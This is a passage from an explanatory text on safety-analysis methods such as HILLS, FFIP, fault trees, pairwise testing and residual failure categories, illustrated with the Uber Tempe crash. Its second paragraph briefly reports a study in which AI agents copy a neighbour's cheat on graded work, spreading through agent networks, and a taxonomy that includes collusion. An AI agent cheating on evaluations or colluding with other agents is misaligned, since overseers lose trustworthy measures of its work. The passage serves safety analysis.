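One remedy is to link causes across the levels of an analysis, as HILLS does by matching guide words. In the Tempe case, an analyst could have linked a change of label to the lost positions, and the lost positions to late braking. Matching guide words doesn't show how likely the whole chain is. Qi and colleagues sketch a network of probabilities for this purpose, but the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly. An event with four yes-or-no causes needs 16, one for each combination of causes, and Qi and colleagues expect them to come from experts and knowledge of the system. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes an alternative called FFIP, which simulates how a failure spreads from one component to another but needs a working model of the components' behaviour. Both approaches can connect only the causes and components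 that somebody has included.

Analysts can also treat the connections between parts as separate items to study. A node for the link between Uber's labelling software and its path predictor would have prompted analysts to ask what happens when the earlier positions don't get through. For groups of agents, one taxonomy summarised in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) has categories for miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The number of possible links grows quickly, from 45 among ten parts to 190 among twenty. Even a full set of links can miss effects that depend on the whole network. Each of Vaid's networks had 768 links between neighbours, and an analyst could write the same row for every one: "agent copies its neighbour's cheat". The analyst couldn't predict from those rows whether the cheating would die out or reach a third of the agents. Running the whole group is more informative,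 and Vaid recommends that developers test agents with access to other agents' graded work. Such tests cost more than tests of one agent, and their results may not apply to a group with different tasks or connections.

Checking pairs of failures is the most direct remedy. At ten minutes each, the 351 pairs in the small grid would take about 59 hours, and the triples would take nearly 490. The *Fault Tree Handbook* describes a table of double failures as feasible only for fairly simple systems. Computers can do more of the work, but *Qualitative Order of Magnitude Energy-Flow-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2014) notes that analysts usually still have to select which combinations to examine, because the effort grows roughly as N^m for m simultaneous faults drawn from N possible faults.

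Checking pairs of conditions may also miss failures that require three or more. Software testers often choose tests that cover every pair of input values, but *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) recommends considering groups of three or four to reduce the risk of missing faults. The Tempe crash probably needed at least three conditions: unstable labels, discarded positions and an operator who was looking away. If any one had been absent, either the software would probably have predicted Herzberg's path in time or the operator could have braked. An analyst who checked only pairs might have found each pair survivable. The model checker that Ortmeier and colleagues used on the Elbe tunnel covers combinations of every size, but only within a formal model that someone must first build.

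For failures outside the model, the usual remedy is a residual category that somebody reviews regularly. TASRA's Type 1 shows that such a category can hold some of the most important cases. The *Fault Tree Handbook* recommends assuming that unspecified failures are critical. In its amplifier example, 28 minor failure modes share the label "other". They make up only 5% of each amplifier's failures but half of the calculated risk from single causes. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic and may lead engineers to spend money on protection against harmless faults, but it gives them a reason to find out what the category contains.

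A residual category fills up only when people notice failures and report them, and it improves the model only if somebody acts on the reports. Uber's operators could use a tablet to record unusual behaviour by the car. They told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians during automated driving, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated people crossing the road. Yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk until Uber added that goal after the crash.
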